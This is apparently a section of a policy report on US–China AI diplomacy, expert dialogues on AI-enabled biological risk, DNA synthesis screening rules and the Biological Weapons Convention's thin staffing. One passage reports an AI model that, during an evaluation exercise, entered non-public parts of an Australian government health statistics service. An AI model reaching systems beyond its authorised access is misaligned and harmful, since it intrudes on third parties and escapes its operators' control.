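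The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what the recipient of a warning should do, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither promised to slow AI development. The published wording on AI also does not mention biological weapons, although a pathogen released in one country could soon reach the other.

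### What an incident channel would do

Commentators have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to pass through embassies, code clerks and translators. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages leave time for translation and thought.

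The hotline was useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards it were going to investigate. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell their purpose. A hotline is most useful when one side can observe an event and might mistake it for an attack.

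AI could cause similar confusion. According to EconoTimes, in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its officials might well have suspected American spies. A working channel would let the US government explain what had happened and help the ministry find and stop the intrusion.

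For that to happen, several people would have to act quickly. The company would have to notice the accident and tell its government. An official would have to decide it was serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing would have to receive the message and pass it to people who could act. The first step has no close equivalent in the nuclear case, because governments own nuclear weapons, while companies own most advanced AI models.

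The recipient must also believe the message. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame it on a runaway model, so the other side would want technical records as proof, but those records might reveal how the model works. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects cooperation to begin with non-sensitive technical information and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

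Past communication between Washington and Beijing has often failed because nobody answered. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, even though a direct telephone link had connected the two defence ministries since 2008. Chinese officials may need permission from their superiors before they speak, and a new line would not change that. This is an argument for regular meetings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) states in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

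The lack of reporting rules is a weakness, but the Cold War hotline also began without them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An AI channel could likewise start with a named office on each side and agree on definitions later. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that one government could still misread a technical fault as an attack until both share criteria for when to give notice and how to respond.

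The channel might be useful against biological misuse if, for instance, an American company found that a user in China was seeking help with a weapon. International health rules already require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, though a suspicious chatbot conversation alone would not trigger that requirement. But neither government has said the channel would carry a warning about such a user, and police or intelligence services might prefer to handle the case themselves.

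### What has happened since September

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's dangers and for people to keep control of AI. It does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a brief item from a news aggregator, reports that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI, but the Chinese account does not mention such an agreement.

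Trump told the summit that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both positions are compatible with a hotline, which would not regulate AI, but they would be harder to reconcile with common requirements for companies. Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the US and Chinese governments next discuss such requirements, covering what developers should have to do before they release a system.

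When Abiri's article appeared on 24 November, Caixin's caption still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. China wants the chips, and Washington regards them as its main advantage. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes a consultant who thinks the two sides will start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

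### Lewis's case for few participants

At the end of August 2026, before the September agreement, Lewis set three conditions for any deal on AI. The parties must see the same danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that they need to act on it. They must also limit the number of participants, which is why Lewis would not start at the UN. Lewis expected that Russia, Europe and perhaps India would ask to join even a negotiation between two powers.

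The reason for the third condition is that each new government brings its own demands and, under consensus, can hold up everyone else's agreement until it gets them. Two governments can also exchange secrets that neither would reveal to a meeting of 189. Lewis warned, however, that China might join a small negotiation to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional arms, China had proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

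Others object that a bargain between two powers leaves out countries that will use the technology or suffer from its misuse. In Delhi, Yoshua Bengio, soon to be co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, wanted to be sure that "everyone is at the table and no one is on the menu", according to dig.watch. At the same session, Guterres warned that without a common baseline, countries would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said that her country of six million people has its own AI safety institute and convenes a forum of 108 small states.

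The accident in Australia illustrates the objection. An American company's model entered an Australian government service, and the Australian government would have learned nothing about it through a US–China channel. More countries are now in this position. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

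### How the two arguments have fared

Lewis wrote that China appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Within three weeks of his writing this, the two governments held their first dialogue, and within four they agreed on the incident channel. It is too early to call the discussion serious, but the speed of the agreement, compared with the four years BWC members have spent on their draft report, supports his view that a small group can reach an agreement faster.

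As the number of supporters grew from 28 to nearly 90, the summit texts became less specific about danger. The change of government in Washington probably mattered more than the growth in numbers. The Seoul statement had almost the same number of signatories as the Bletchley one but was stronger on biology, and the countries that refused to sign in Paris were the United States and Britain, both early supporters.

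Opposition from the United States and Russia, rather than the number of members, was also the obstacle in the talks on autonomous weapons, and any small forum of military powers would have to include both countries. The BWC fits Lewis's account better. Iran has repeatedly held up agreement there, and nobody would invite it to a meeting of the leading AI powers. The dispute over access to biological equipment exists because so many importing countries take part.

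Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in the same week as the autonomous weapons conference and issued a joint declaration on 19 November. Its four points covered UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which contains nothing on AI or biological weapons. With only three participants, the leaders could agree quickly, but there was little they wanted to agree on. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, and Putin said that the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

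Large groups of states have sometimes agreed quickly. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the accident, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that obliges a state to notify any country an accident might affect. The convention required only information, but the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is also modest. Chernobyl had given governments a shared sense of danger, which is the first condition Lewis lists. That condition explains the record better than his third one does, which suggests that a notification rule for AI incidents may not need to be limited to two countries.

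The BWC began as a bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union, which presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1971. Other governments negotiated changes before the treaty opened for signature the following April. Lewis's sequence therefore worked, with two rivals agreeing first and nearly every other country joining later. But the superpowers left out a provision in an earlier British draft that would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate reported attacks. Their text directed complaints to the Security Council instead, where each of them had a veto.

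## Unofficial expert talks on AI and biology

The US and Chinese governments have not said whether their new dialogue on AI will cover biological weapons. Experts from both countries have discussed AI and biology at unofficial meetings since 2024. Diplomats call such talks Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials attend in a personal capacity.

An official who makes a proposal in a negotiation reveals what their government might accept, so few officials propose anything their ministry has not cleared. A professor or a retired general can try out an uncleared idea and report how the other side reacted, and the government can disown the idea if the reaction is bad. Experts can also draft text for delegates, who would rather amend a draft than start from nothing when they are short of time, especially if people from rival countries have already accepted the draft.

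The usual model for unofficial expert talks is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met during the Cold War. At a meeting in India in 1964, two American scientists argued that defences against nuclear missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. The Soviet participants disagreed, and in 1967 their premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument at a meeting with President Johnson. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet scientists had taken the argument home, but the defences were also expensive and worked badly, so it is hard to know how much the conferences contributed to the treaty.

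### The INHR/CNAS dialogue

INHR, a small organisation based in the United States and Geneva, runs a dialogue on the safety of military AI with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The participants are retired generals, diplomats, researchers and business people from 13 countries, including China, Russia, India and the United States. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology. In 2025 the group met other experts at a UN conference on AI and at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), both in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

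The outcome was INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a list of 20 measures against dangers that could have a global impact. ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the combination of AI and biology.) Governments should, among other things:

- build their own capacity to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities, without making anything dangerous in a laboratory to prove the point
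- make safety evaluations of such models routine, and consider what should happen when a model turns out to be dangerous
- consider whether to restrict the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data
- name one office that other governments can contact about AI and biology
- share information about threats
- require the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA
- consider creating a body to give BWC members scientific advice

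Fourteen organisations endorsed the list, including INHR, Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and St Petersburg State University. CNAS staff helped draft it, but CNAS does not endorse statements as an institution. Individual participants may disagree with parts of the list.

Broad support meant weaker commitments on some of the most contentious points. Under the list, governments would only "consider" measures such as limits on open models and mandates for companies, which commits them to very little. The experts were behind the diplomats on scientific advice, since BWC members had decided in 2022 to develop an advisory body and were already arguing over its details. The contact office is a better idea than it looks, because any government could name one tomorrow without negotiating, which would give people a place to report suspicious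 users.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Computer scientists dominate the second series of talks. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the dialogues in the tradition of Pugwash. The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, covered AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR, one of Zhang's institutes, published the resulting statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

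The signatories regard cyberattacks as the immediate danger and biology as "the same pattern, on a slower timeline". On novices they are careful, writing that the models of mid-2025 could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work, which is about as much as the trial by Hong and colleagues supports. They recommend that:

- only vetted researchers should have access to the most dangerous biological abilities and datasets until better defences exist
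- developers of open-weight models should remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which may slow its spread but will not stop it for good
- governments should evaluate models themselves, with levels of oversight like the biosafety levels that laboratories use
- governments should coordinate on "comprehensive and mandatory" screening of synthetic DNA and RNA as an immediate priority

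They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility. They also want a legal compact for cyberattacks that would trigger testing and delay the release of a dangerous model, but they ask for nothing as firm on biology.

The English and Chinese versions differ. The English footnote defines "non-state actors" as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm working for a government could therefore be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The closing appeal mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences do no harm in an appeal by scientists, but diplomats who wanted to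 borrow the text would have to settle the definition first, and state-sponsored hacking is among the accusations the two governments argue about most.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

When the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) planned its AIxBio Global Forum in 2024, it had to decide how closely to tie the forum to the UN. In a design paper, NTI (2024) compared existing organisations. The UN's civil aviation agency has official standing but takes more than two years to write a standard. IBBIS, an independent foundation in Geneva that works on DNA screening, can move faster but may have limited reach without official ties. NTI chose to keep the forum independent, at least for the short term.

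The forum has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists employees of Google DeepMind and of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, scientists from Nigeria, India and Jordan, and the biologist Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University. In 2025 the forum issued a public statement, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which more than 40 people have signed, including one from Anthropic and several from Chinese institutions. The signatories warned that, without safeguards, a malicious group might be able to design pathogens worse than natural ones within a few years. But their request to governments was general, and the three actions NTI proposed alongside it, in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, were mostly about paying for safeguards and encouraging their use.

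In a newer, more specific project, NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that works in China and Singapore, have brought together people in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States who test models for biological abilities. Like the official network of testing institutes, the group wants comparable results, so it plans to agree on common terms and a minimum list of what every test report should contain. It also wants readers to know the limits of the tests, since "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk" (NTI, 2026).

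The unofficial group fills a gap because the official network does not include China and has run no joint exercise on biology. The group compares published methods, so nobody has to share sensitive test questions, but it can do little with tests whose details governments keep secret.

### Who checks an order for DNA

These experts agree most on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) reached the same conclusion in a separate dialogue. After a meeting in Beijing in November 2025, the two organisations set out their common position in the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* (2026). According to NTI, it calls for mandatory screening of both orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. The co-chairs also agreed that nobody should ever create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built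 from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

Biologists commonly order DNA from companies that build the requested sequence and ship it. A company that screens orders checks whether the sequence matches part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer is genuine and has a good reason to want it. The customer check matters because vaccine researchers legitimately order parts of dangerous viruses. Screening appeals to people worried about AI because it works at the point where a design becomes a physical thing, whichever model produced the design.

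The United States adopted a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it divides the work:

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Laboratories with federal money for life sciences | Buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and machines that make them, only from certified suppliers |
| Suppliers | Screen orders, verify customers, report orders that still worry them, and keep records for at least eight years |
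| Makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory | Build machines that refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| The National Institute of Standards and Technology | Set standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test suppliers and their software |

Operators of the screening software must also report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. These penalties are the policy's main improvement over the 2024 framework it replaces, which relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance.

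The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover buyers who use private money. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for screening to be required by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies also signed the letter, which FAI, a think tank, helped to organise. Both houses of Congress have bills on the subject, and NTI has endorsed one led by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. Bills that do not pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress.

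Britain issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also describes an initiative in New Zealand.

### Why one country's rules are not enough

Screening DNA orders takes time and money. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) points out that companies that skip it can offer lower prices and faster delivery. A national law removes this advantage among domestic suppliers, but DNA is easy to ship, so they lose business to foreign companies with looser rules. The country's people also remain exposed to pathogens made abroad. Checking customers is harder across borders too, since a supplier in one country may know little about a small institute in another.

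Hopkins argues that if suppliers have to screen in order to sell to American customers, many foreign companies will do so without a treaty. That is plausible for companies that export to the United States, but the requirement would have much less effect on suppliers that sell only in their own countries. The American requirement also currently applies only to purchases by federally funded laboratories.

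No treaty requires screening of made-to-order DNA, and Security Council Resolution 1540 leaves each state to decide how to treat it. A shared standard would help exporters, who might otherwise have to follow several governments' lists of dangerous sequences. Governments could agree on a standard without addressing the BWC's dispute over exports, though an importing country might suspect that the shared list was another way to refuse it supplies.

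The benefits of screening are less certain than the agreement among experts suggests. Sentinel Bio, an American funder that has promoted screening for years, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, which sets out this goal, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) concede that technical progress could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Governments should therefore treat screening as one safeguard among several and write rules that they can update quickly.

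### From Tianjin to the BWC draft report

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines grew out of a 2016 proposal by China, which Pakistan later joined, that BWC members develop a model code of conduct for biologists. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership then worked on the code with scientists from about 20 countries. In 2021 they finished ten principles for institutions to use in their own codes, on topics such as training, managing research and publishing results. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the principles that July.

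The scientists' work turned a Chinese proposal into a text with American co-authors, and in 2022 the United States supported it at the BWC. By August 2026 the working group's draft contained a single sentence about the guidelines, and delegations were fighting over its verb. CBW Events records four positions:

| Delegation | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | Recalled that an earlier draft had "endorse"; would go no lower than "acknowledge" |
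| Iran | "Take note of" |
| United States | Delete the sentence |
| Russia | Disagreed with the United States, without backing a particular verb |

Endorsing a document means approving of it, while taking note of it means recording that it exists. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval in its own resolutions. "Acknowledge" falls somewhere between the two, and diplomats like it because its meaning is less precisely defined.

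None of these verbs would oblige a laboratory to do anything. Universities can already adopt the guidelines, and they could ignore an endorsement. One would mostly help officials and scientists who are trying to persuade an employer, because they could cite the approval of 189 states. The benefit would be modest, though real in countries without their own code.

CBW Events gives no reason for the American proposal and reports no settlement by the end of the session. The principles had not changed since 2022, so the change of administration in Washington may explain the proposal. The guidelines' name may also have played a part. China has promoted them as a Chinese contribution, and an American delegate may find it awkward to praise a document named after a Chinese city, even though Americans helped to write it.

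### Whether such talks change official positions

The Tianjin case is good evidence that experts can supply negotiators with text, but it gives little evidence that they change a government's position. China wanted a code before the scientists met, and the United States turned against the scientists' code after they had finished it. The scientists did, however, make a Chinese idea acceptable to the US government for a time.

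The dialogues do not seem to have prompted the new White House policy on screening. It came within a year of the recommendations by INHR, NTI and CACDA, and the London meeting, but the executive order behind it dates from May 2025, before any of the three, and the framework it replaced was older still. Hopkins attributes the American momentum to bipartisan worries about national security, industry support, and incidents that had raised concern. The dialogues might have had more influence in China, where CACDA has close official ties and would be unlikely to sign a call for mandatory screening that the foreign ministry strongly opposed. CACDA's signature therefore suggests that the ministry tolerates the idea, but it is not evidence that the dialogue produced it.

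The agreement between the dialogues is also weaker evidence than the number of statements suggests, because many of the same people wrote or signed them. Bengio and Yao belong to the London group and signed the forum's statement. Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Concordia AI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio and an Indian military institute all endorsed INHR's list and have people in NTI's forum. Tessa Alexanian, who built a screening tool at IBBIS, has since moved to Sentinel Bio to lead its work on DNA. This familiarity helps people from rival countries speak frankly, but it also makes the dialogues' recommendations to diplomats less independent.

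The influence of these talks would be hard to prove even if it existed. Participants keep the discussions private so they can speak freely, and an official who picks up an idea there has good reason to present it as the ministry's own. American and Chinese experts had discussed military AI for five years, in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, by the time Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the presidents would have said the same without that dialogue.

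An older and clearer case is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where biologists discussed how to handle the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. They recommended precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health, which had helped to pay for the meeting, turned the recommendations into rules for its grant holders the following year. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at the same place to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The 1975 biologists had a single agency that wanted their advice and could act on it alone, an advantage the 2026 experts lack on most questions. A government that wants DNA screening is in much the same position as that agency, at least within its own borders,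 whereas the sentence on the Tianjin guidelines needs the consent of every delegation.

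## Shortages of technical staff in delegations and secretariats

Any BWC delegation can block a text, but many are too small to follow the drafting. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2025) for the working group's August 2025 session names about 480 people from 122 of the 189 members. More than half of the delegations had three people or fewer. Britain had the most, with 14, followed by Russia with 12 and the United States, Kenya and Saudi Arabia with 11 each.

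Even these figures make delegations look larger than they were. Three of Costa Rica's five delegation members were interns. Most diplomats in Geneva also have other work. Meyer, the working group's chair, told delegates in August 2026 that the city has 13 disarmament ambassadors, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Other countries cover disarmament from missions that also deal with trade, health and refugees. Cameroon's list for 2025 includes a counsellor responsible for both human rights and disarmament. Talks on a plastics treaty were held in the same building that August, so small missions had to follow two negotiations at once.

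About 35 of the 122 delegations listed someone from a scientific, health or veterinary body. The number with scientific expertise may be higher, because Saudi Arabia described nine of its people only as "delegate" and some diplomats have science degrees. No government listed anyone with a post in AI. The few people with such jobs came with non-governmental organisations. One was the head of Concordia AI, who was on NTI's list. NTI listed ten people, as many as China.

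### Five rooms at once

When the working group split into five parallel groups on Wednesday 19 August 2026, a number of delegations had "just one person available most of the time", as CBW Events reports. A lone delegate could attend only one group and had to rely on short reports to the plenary for the other four. The groups on verification and confidence-building measures reported no specific outcome that day, so delegates who had missed them learned almost nothing about them from the plenary.

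The August 2025 list gives an idea of how many delegations this affected:

| People in the delegation | Number of delegations | Groups it could attend at once, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 2 |
| 3 | 22 | 3 |
| 4 | 18 | 4 |
| 5 or more | 37 | 5 |

If delegations were the same size in 2026, only 37 could have had someone in every room, and only if their interns and ambassadors took part as negotiators.

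Richer countries had the same difficulty. On Friday, when Peru presented a compromise on confidence-building measures, Australia, which had listed five people the year before, said that as a small delegation it had not "been able to be in all rooms at once" and was seeing the text for the first time. Later that afternoon it sent word that it could accept the paragraph, which then passed. Spain had missed the talks on a paragraph about science because its delegate was in other meetings, and it objected in the plenary to the paragraph's wording on gender. Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo also raised concerns, and the discussion went on until Pakistan pointed out that it was not asking anyone to adopt the paragraph yet. Meyer complained during the week that delegations were bringing proposals to the plenary that they should have made in the groups, though some of those delegations had been in other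 meetings when the groups met.

Parallel groups were still a reasonable choice. One three-hour meeting for each of the five groups in turn would have taken two and a half days, half of the December session. A written summary from each group every evening would have taken little work and helped the delegations that could not attend.

A small delegation can also have considerable influence on one subject. Peru listed two people in 2025, yet led the group on confidence-building measures a year later. India named nine other governments that had worked on its sanctions compromise, including Cuba, which had listed two people, and Belarus, which had listed one. But a government that sends its only delegate to the sanctions talks has no say on verification until the text is nearly finished.

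### A secretariat of four

Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, told the August 2025 session in a video message that the BWC lacked "sustainable funding and dedicated technical capacity". According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), members created the unit in 2006 and decided in 2022 to increase its staff from three to four. The members pay for it themselves, although its offices are in the UN's disarmament department. The bodies that oversee the bans on chemical weapons (the OPCW) and the spread of nuclear weapons (the IAEA) are far larger. In its revised 2025 budget, the OPCW (2024) set aside €33.9 million for verification and inspections alone.

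| | BWC Implementation Support Unit | OPCW (chemical weapons) | International Atomic Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | About 500 | About 2,500 |
| Yearly budget | About $2 million for the whole treaty | €33.9 million for verification and inspections, plus other programmes | More than €400 million |
| Inspects sites | No | Yes | Yes |

Most of the staffing gap exists because the two larger organisations send out inspectors, and the nuclear agency also runs laboratories and aid programmes. But four people, or one for every 47 members, is a small staff even for an office that does only administrative work. They organise the meetings, collect the yearly confidence-building reports, keep a database of offers and requests for help, and encourage more states to join. During the August 2026 session, the unit also issued five new versions of the draft report in five days, and one delegate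 suggested printing them on different coloured paper so that people could tell them apart.

In December 2025, an intern typed delegations' amendments, and amendments to those amendments, into the draft on the big screen. Richard Guthrie called the intern the "unsung hero of the week" in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025), and thought the talks would otherwise have gone even more slowly.

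The unit will probably grow if the draft report passes. The proposed science body would bring three new posts. In February 2026 delegations also agreed on a paragraph that expands the unit's role, but according to CBW Events they left the number of new staff blank until they know what the rest of the report will require. Meanwhile, members have no working forum to consider whether the unit's four staff are enough. The annual meeting is supposed to discuss the unit's report and the budget, but the dispute over observers has prevented it from doing so properly since 2022.

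### What the shortage of money did to meetings

The UN has been short of cash for several years because some members, above all the United States, pay their dues late or only in part. In December 2025 the General Assembly cut the regular budget for 2026 by about 7 percent and abolished more than 2,000 posts. The effect on the BWC and the CCW is mostly indirect because the members of each treaty pay for its meetings through separate contributions. The BWC working group met for its full 15 days in both 2025 and 2026, and the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons also met as planned.

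The annual meeting of CCW members in November 2025 lost the most time. It was cut from three days to one and then lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella (2025) in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. Varella does not mention money as a reason. The Ugandan diplomat who presided had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would be short, and the eastern European states had given up their turn to name a president for the 2026 Review Conference. Varella is not surprised that few governments wanted the presidency, because some states had so often used procedural objections to prevent debate.

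Unpaid contributions can also stop meetings from being held. In 2017, CCW members owed so much that the expert group on autonomous weapons had to cancel its first session, planned for August.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Delegates need some knowledge of biology to judge whether a new question on a declaration form would reveal anything useful, or which equipment is worth controlling. Governments without a biologist tend to work from other governments' papers. According to CBW Events, the six papers that delegates cited most often when the working group first discussed science, in August 2023, came from four countries: Britain, Iran, Russia and the United States. All four listed scientists or health officials in their delegations two years later.

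Specialists from developing countries are in great demand. Uganda's delegation includes Peter Babigumira Ahabwe, an adviser on epidemics to its health ministry. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed him as a speaker on three consecutive days during the August 2026 session, at events about mirror life, the biotechnology industry and help after an attack. In the plenary, Uganda cited its frequent outbreaks in arguing for a regional balance among the experts on the science body. Its delegate said it would be shocking if others met to discuss such outbreaks without anyone from the countries affected.

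Delegates mostly discuss AI outside the formal meeting. On 19 August 2026, the United States and Germany held a lunchtime event on using AI to carry out the treaty. The next morning, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had 45 minutes to explain what their systems could do. A diplomat who knows little about AI can hardly question such a briefing, and may say nothing about the subject in the negotiations. Delegates also stay quiet for other reasons. Few delegations spoke about anything on the first day of the session, and Guthrie found that a number of delegates were being cautious at a sensitive time.

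Very few people know both AI and biology well. A virologist can tell whether a chatbot's advice would work in a laboratory, but may not know whether the testers got the best answers the model could give. An AI engineer is likely to have the opposite problem. A government needs both kinds of knowledge to understand why studies disagree about how much AI helps novices, and whether newer models would change the results.

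Diplomats usually change posts every three or four years, about as long as the working group has existed. In his farewell speech on 21 August 2026, Leonardo Bencini said he did not "see many faces who were there in 2022". The group has had two chairs, and one of its two vice-chairs and some of the Friends of the Chair have also changed.

When diplomats leave, their delegations lose track of what earlier texts meant. The delegates who were unsure in August what "biannually" meant could have asked anyone who attended the 2011 conference, or checked a 2018 secretariat document that recorded the practice. The consensus rule is a more serious example. In December 2025 Guthrie wondered how many of the delegates defending it knew what their own governments had said in 2001, when the rule allowed the United States to stop the verification talks.

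Scientists may know as little about UN negotiations as diplomats do about biology. In August 2025, Morocco and Togo each sent only one delegate, the director of a national hygiene institute. Both directors presumably knew more about disease than most other delegates, but a newcomer to the UN may not realise that removing a pair of square brackets from a draft can settle a dispute.

Guthrie also suggested that governments bring people who have run aid projects, to help design the cooperation fund.

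### Paying for people to attend

The most direct remedy is to pay for travel. The secretariat's sponsorship programme brought 33 experts from developing countries to the August 2026 session, with money from Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Britain and the European Union. A year earlier, 45 members had sent one or two people and 67 had sent nobody, so even if each expert came from a different country, the programme would have reached only a fraction of those that need it. A similar CCW programme relied on Australia and the Philippines for new money in its latest reporting period, according to the United Nations (2025).

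Sponsorship can add a second person to a delegation, which lets it cover two meetings at once. It does less for continuity, because the funding is voluntary and the same expert may not be able to return. There is also little evidence of what it achieves. *Reflections on the Biological Weapons Convention*, written by someone who attended as an observer in December 2023, considers whether paying people to go is worth the cost, but describes the attempt as hand-waving. It also calls the convention "dysfunctional and slow". If so, better attendance might not be worth much.

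The organisers could find out more with little effort, because they know whom they have sponsored and the UN publishes recordings of the meetings. They could check whether sponsored experts spoke, joined the small groups or came back, and whether their governments sent a confidence-building report the following year.

### Briefings, courses and fellowships

Briefings are cheap and can reach many people at once. In August 2026, UNIDIR and the treaty's secretariat held two science briefings, and the EU paid for a simulation in which diplomats handled an outbreak linked to AI. Participants in the simulation needed no technical background, but places were limited.

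Small delegations also have trouble attending side events. UNODA's programme for the five days lists 12, and each overlapped with another. UNIDIR's briefing on the proposed science body, for example, took place at the same time as an American event on help after an attack. A delegate without colleagues could have attended at most six in full, and only by giving up lunch every day.

Longer courses reach fewer people. The UN has run a disarmament fellowship for young officials since 1979, but it has only about 25 places a year, so a country can expect a place roughly every eight years. The EU's Youth for Biosecurity fellowship gives young scientists from the global South three months of training on the treaty. They may become good delegates in ten years if their governments hire them. The UN's training institute, UNITAR, has 122 budgeted posts, about 30 times as many as the BWC's secretariat,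 but its staff cover many subjects besides disarmament (UNITAR, 2025).

The EU has given more than €14 million to support the BWC since 2006, mostly for training and similar work in developing countries, according to UNODA. This averages around €700,000 a year, equal to about a third of the treaty's own budget. The results are hard to measure. Training may have contributed to the recent rise in confidence-building reports, but in 2024 the secretariat also introduced an electronic platform that may have made them easier to submit. Mauritania and Tunisia both held national workshops with foreign funding in 2025, but they had already been reporting regularly. Comoros is a more encouraging case. It joined the treaty in February 2025, held a workshop in July and sent three people to Geneva in August, including a doctor who specialises in infectious diseases.

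The EU's own checks will not settle the question. The Council of the European Union (2025) decision that funds the latest projects bases their evaluation on reports from UNODA, which runs them. UNODA knows the projects best but has an interest in their success.

Training also loses its value when the diplomat moves to another post. Part of the latest EU money therefore goes to national contact points, the officials at home who prepare their country's reports and coordinate its work on the treaty. They may stay in their posts longer than a diplomat in Geneva and can use what they learn whether or not the negotiations succeed.

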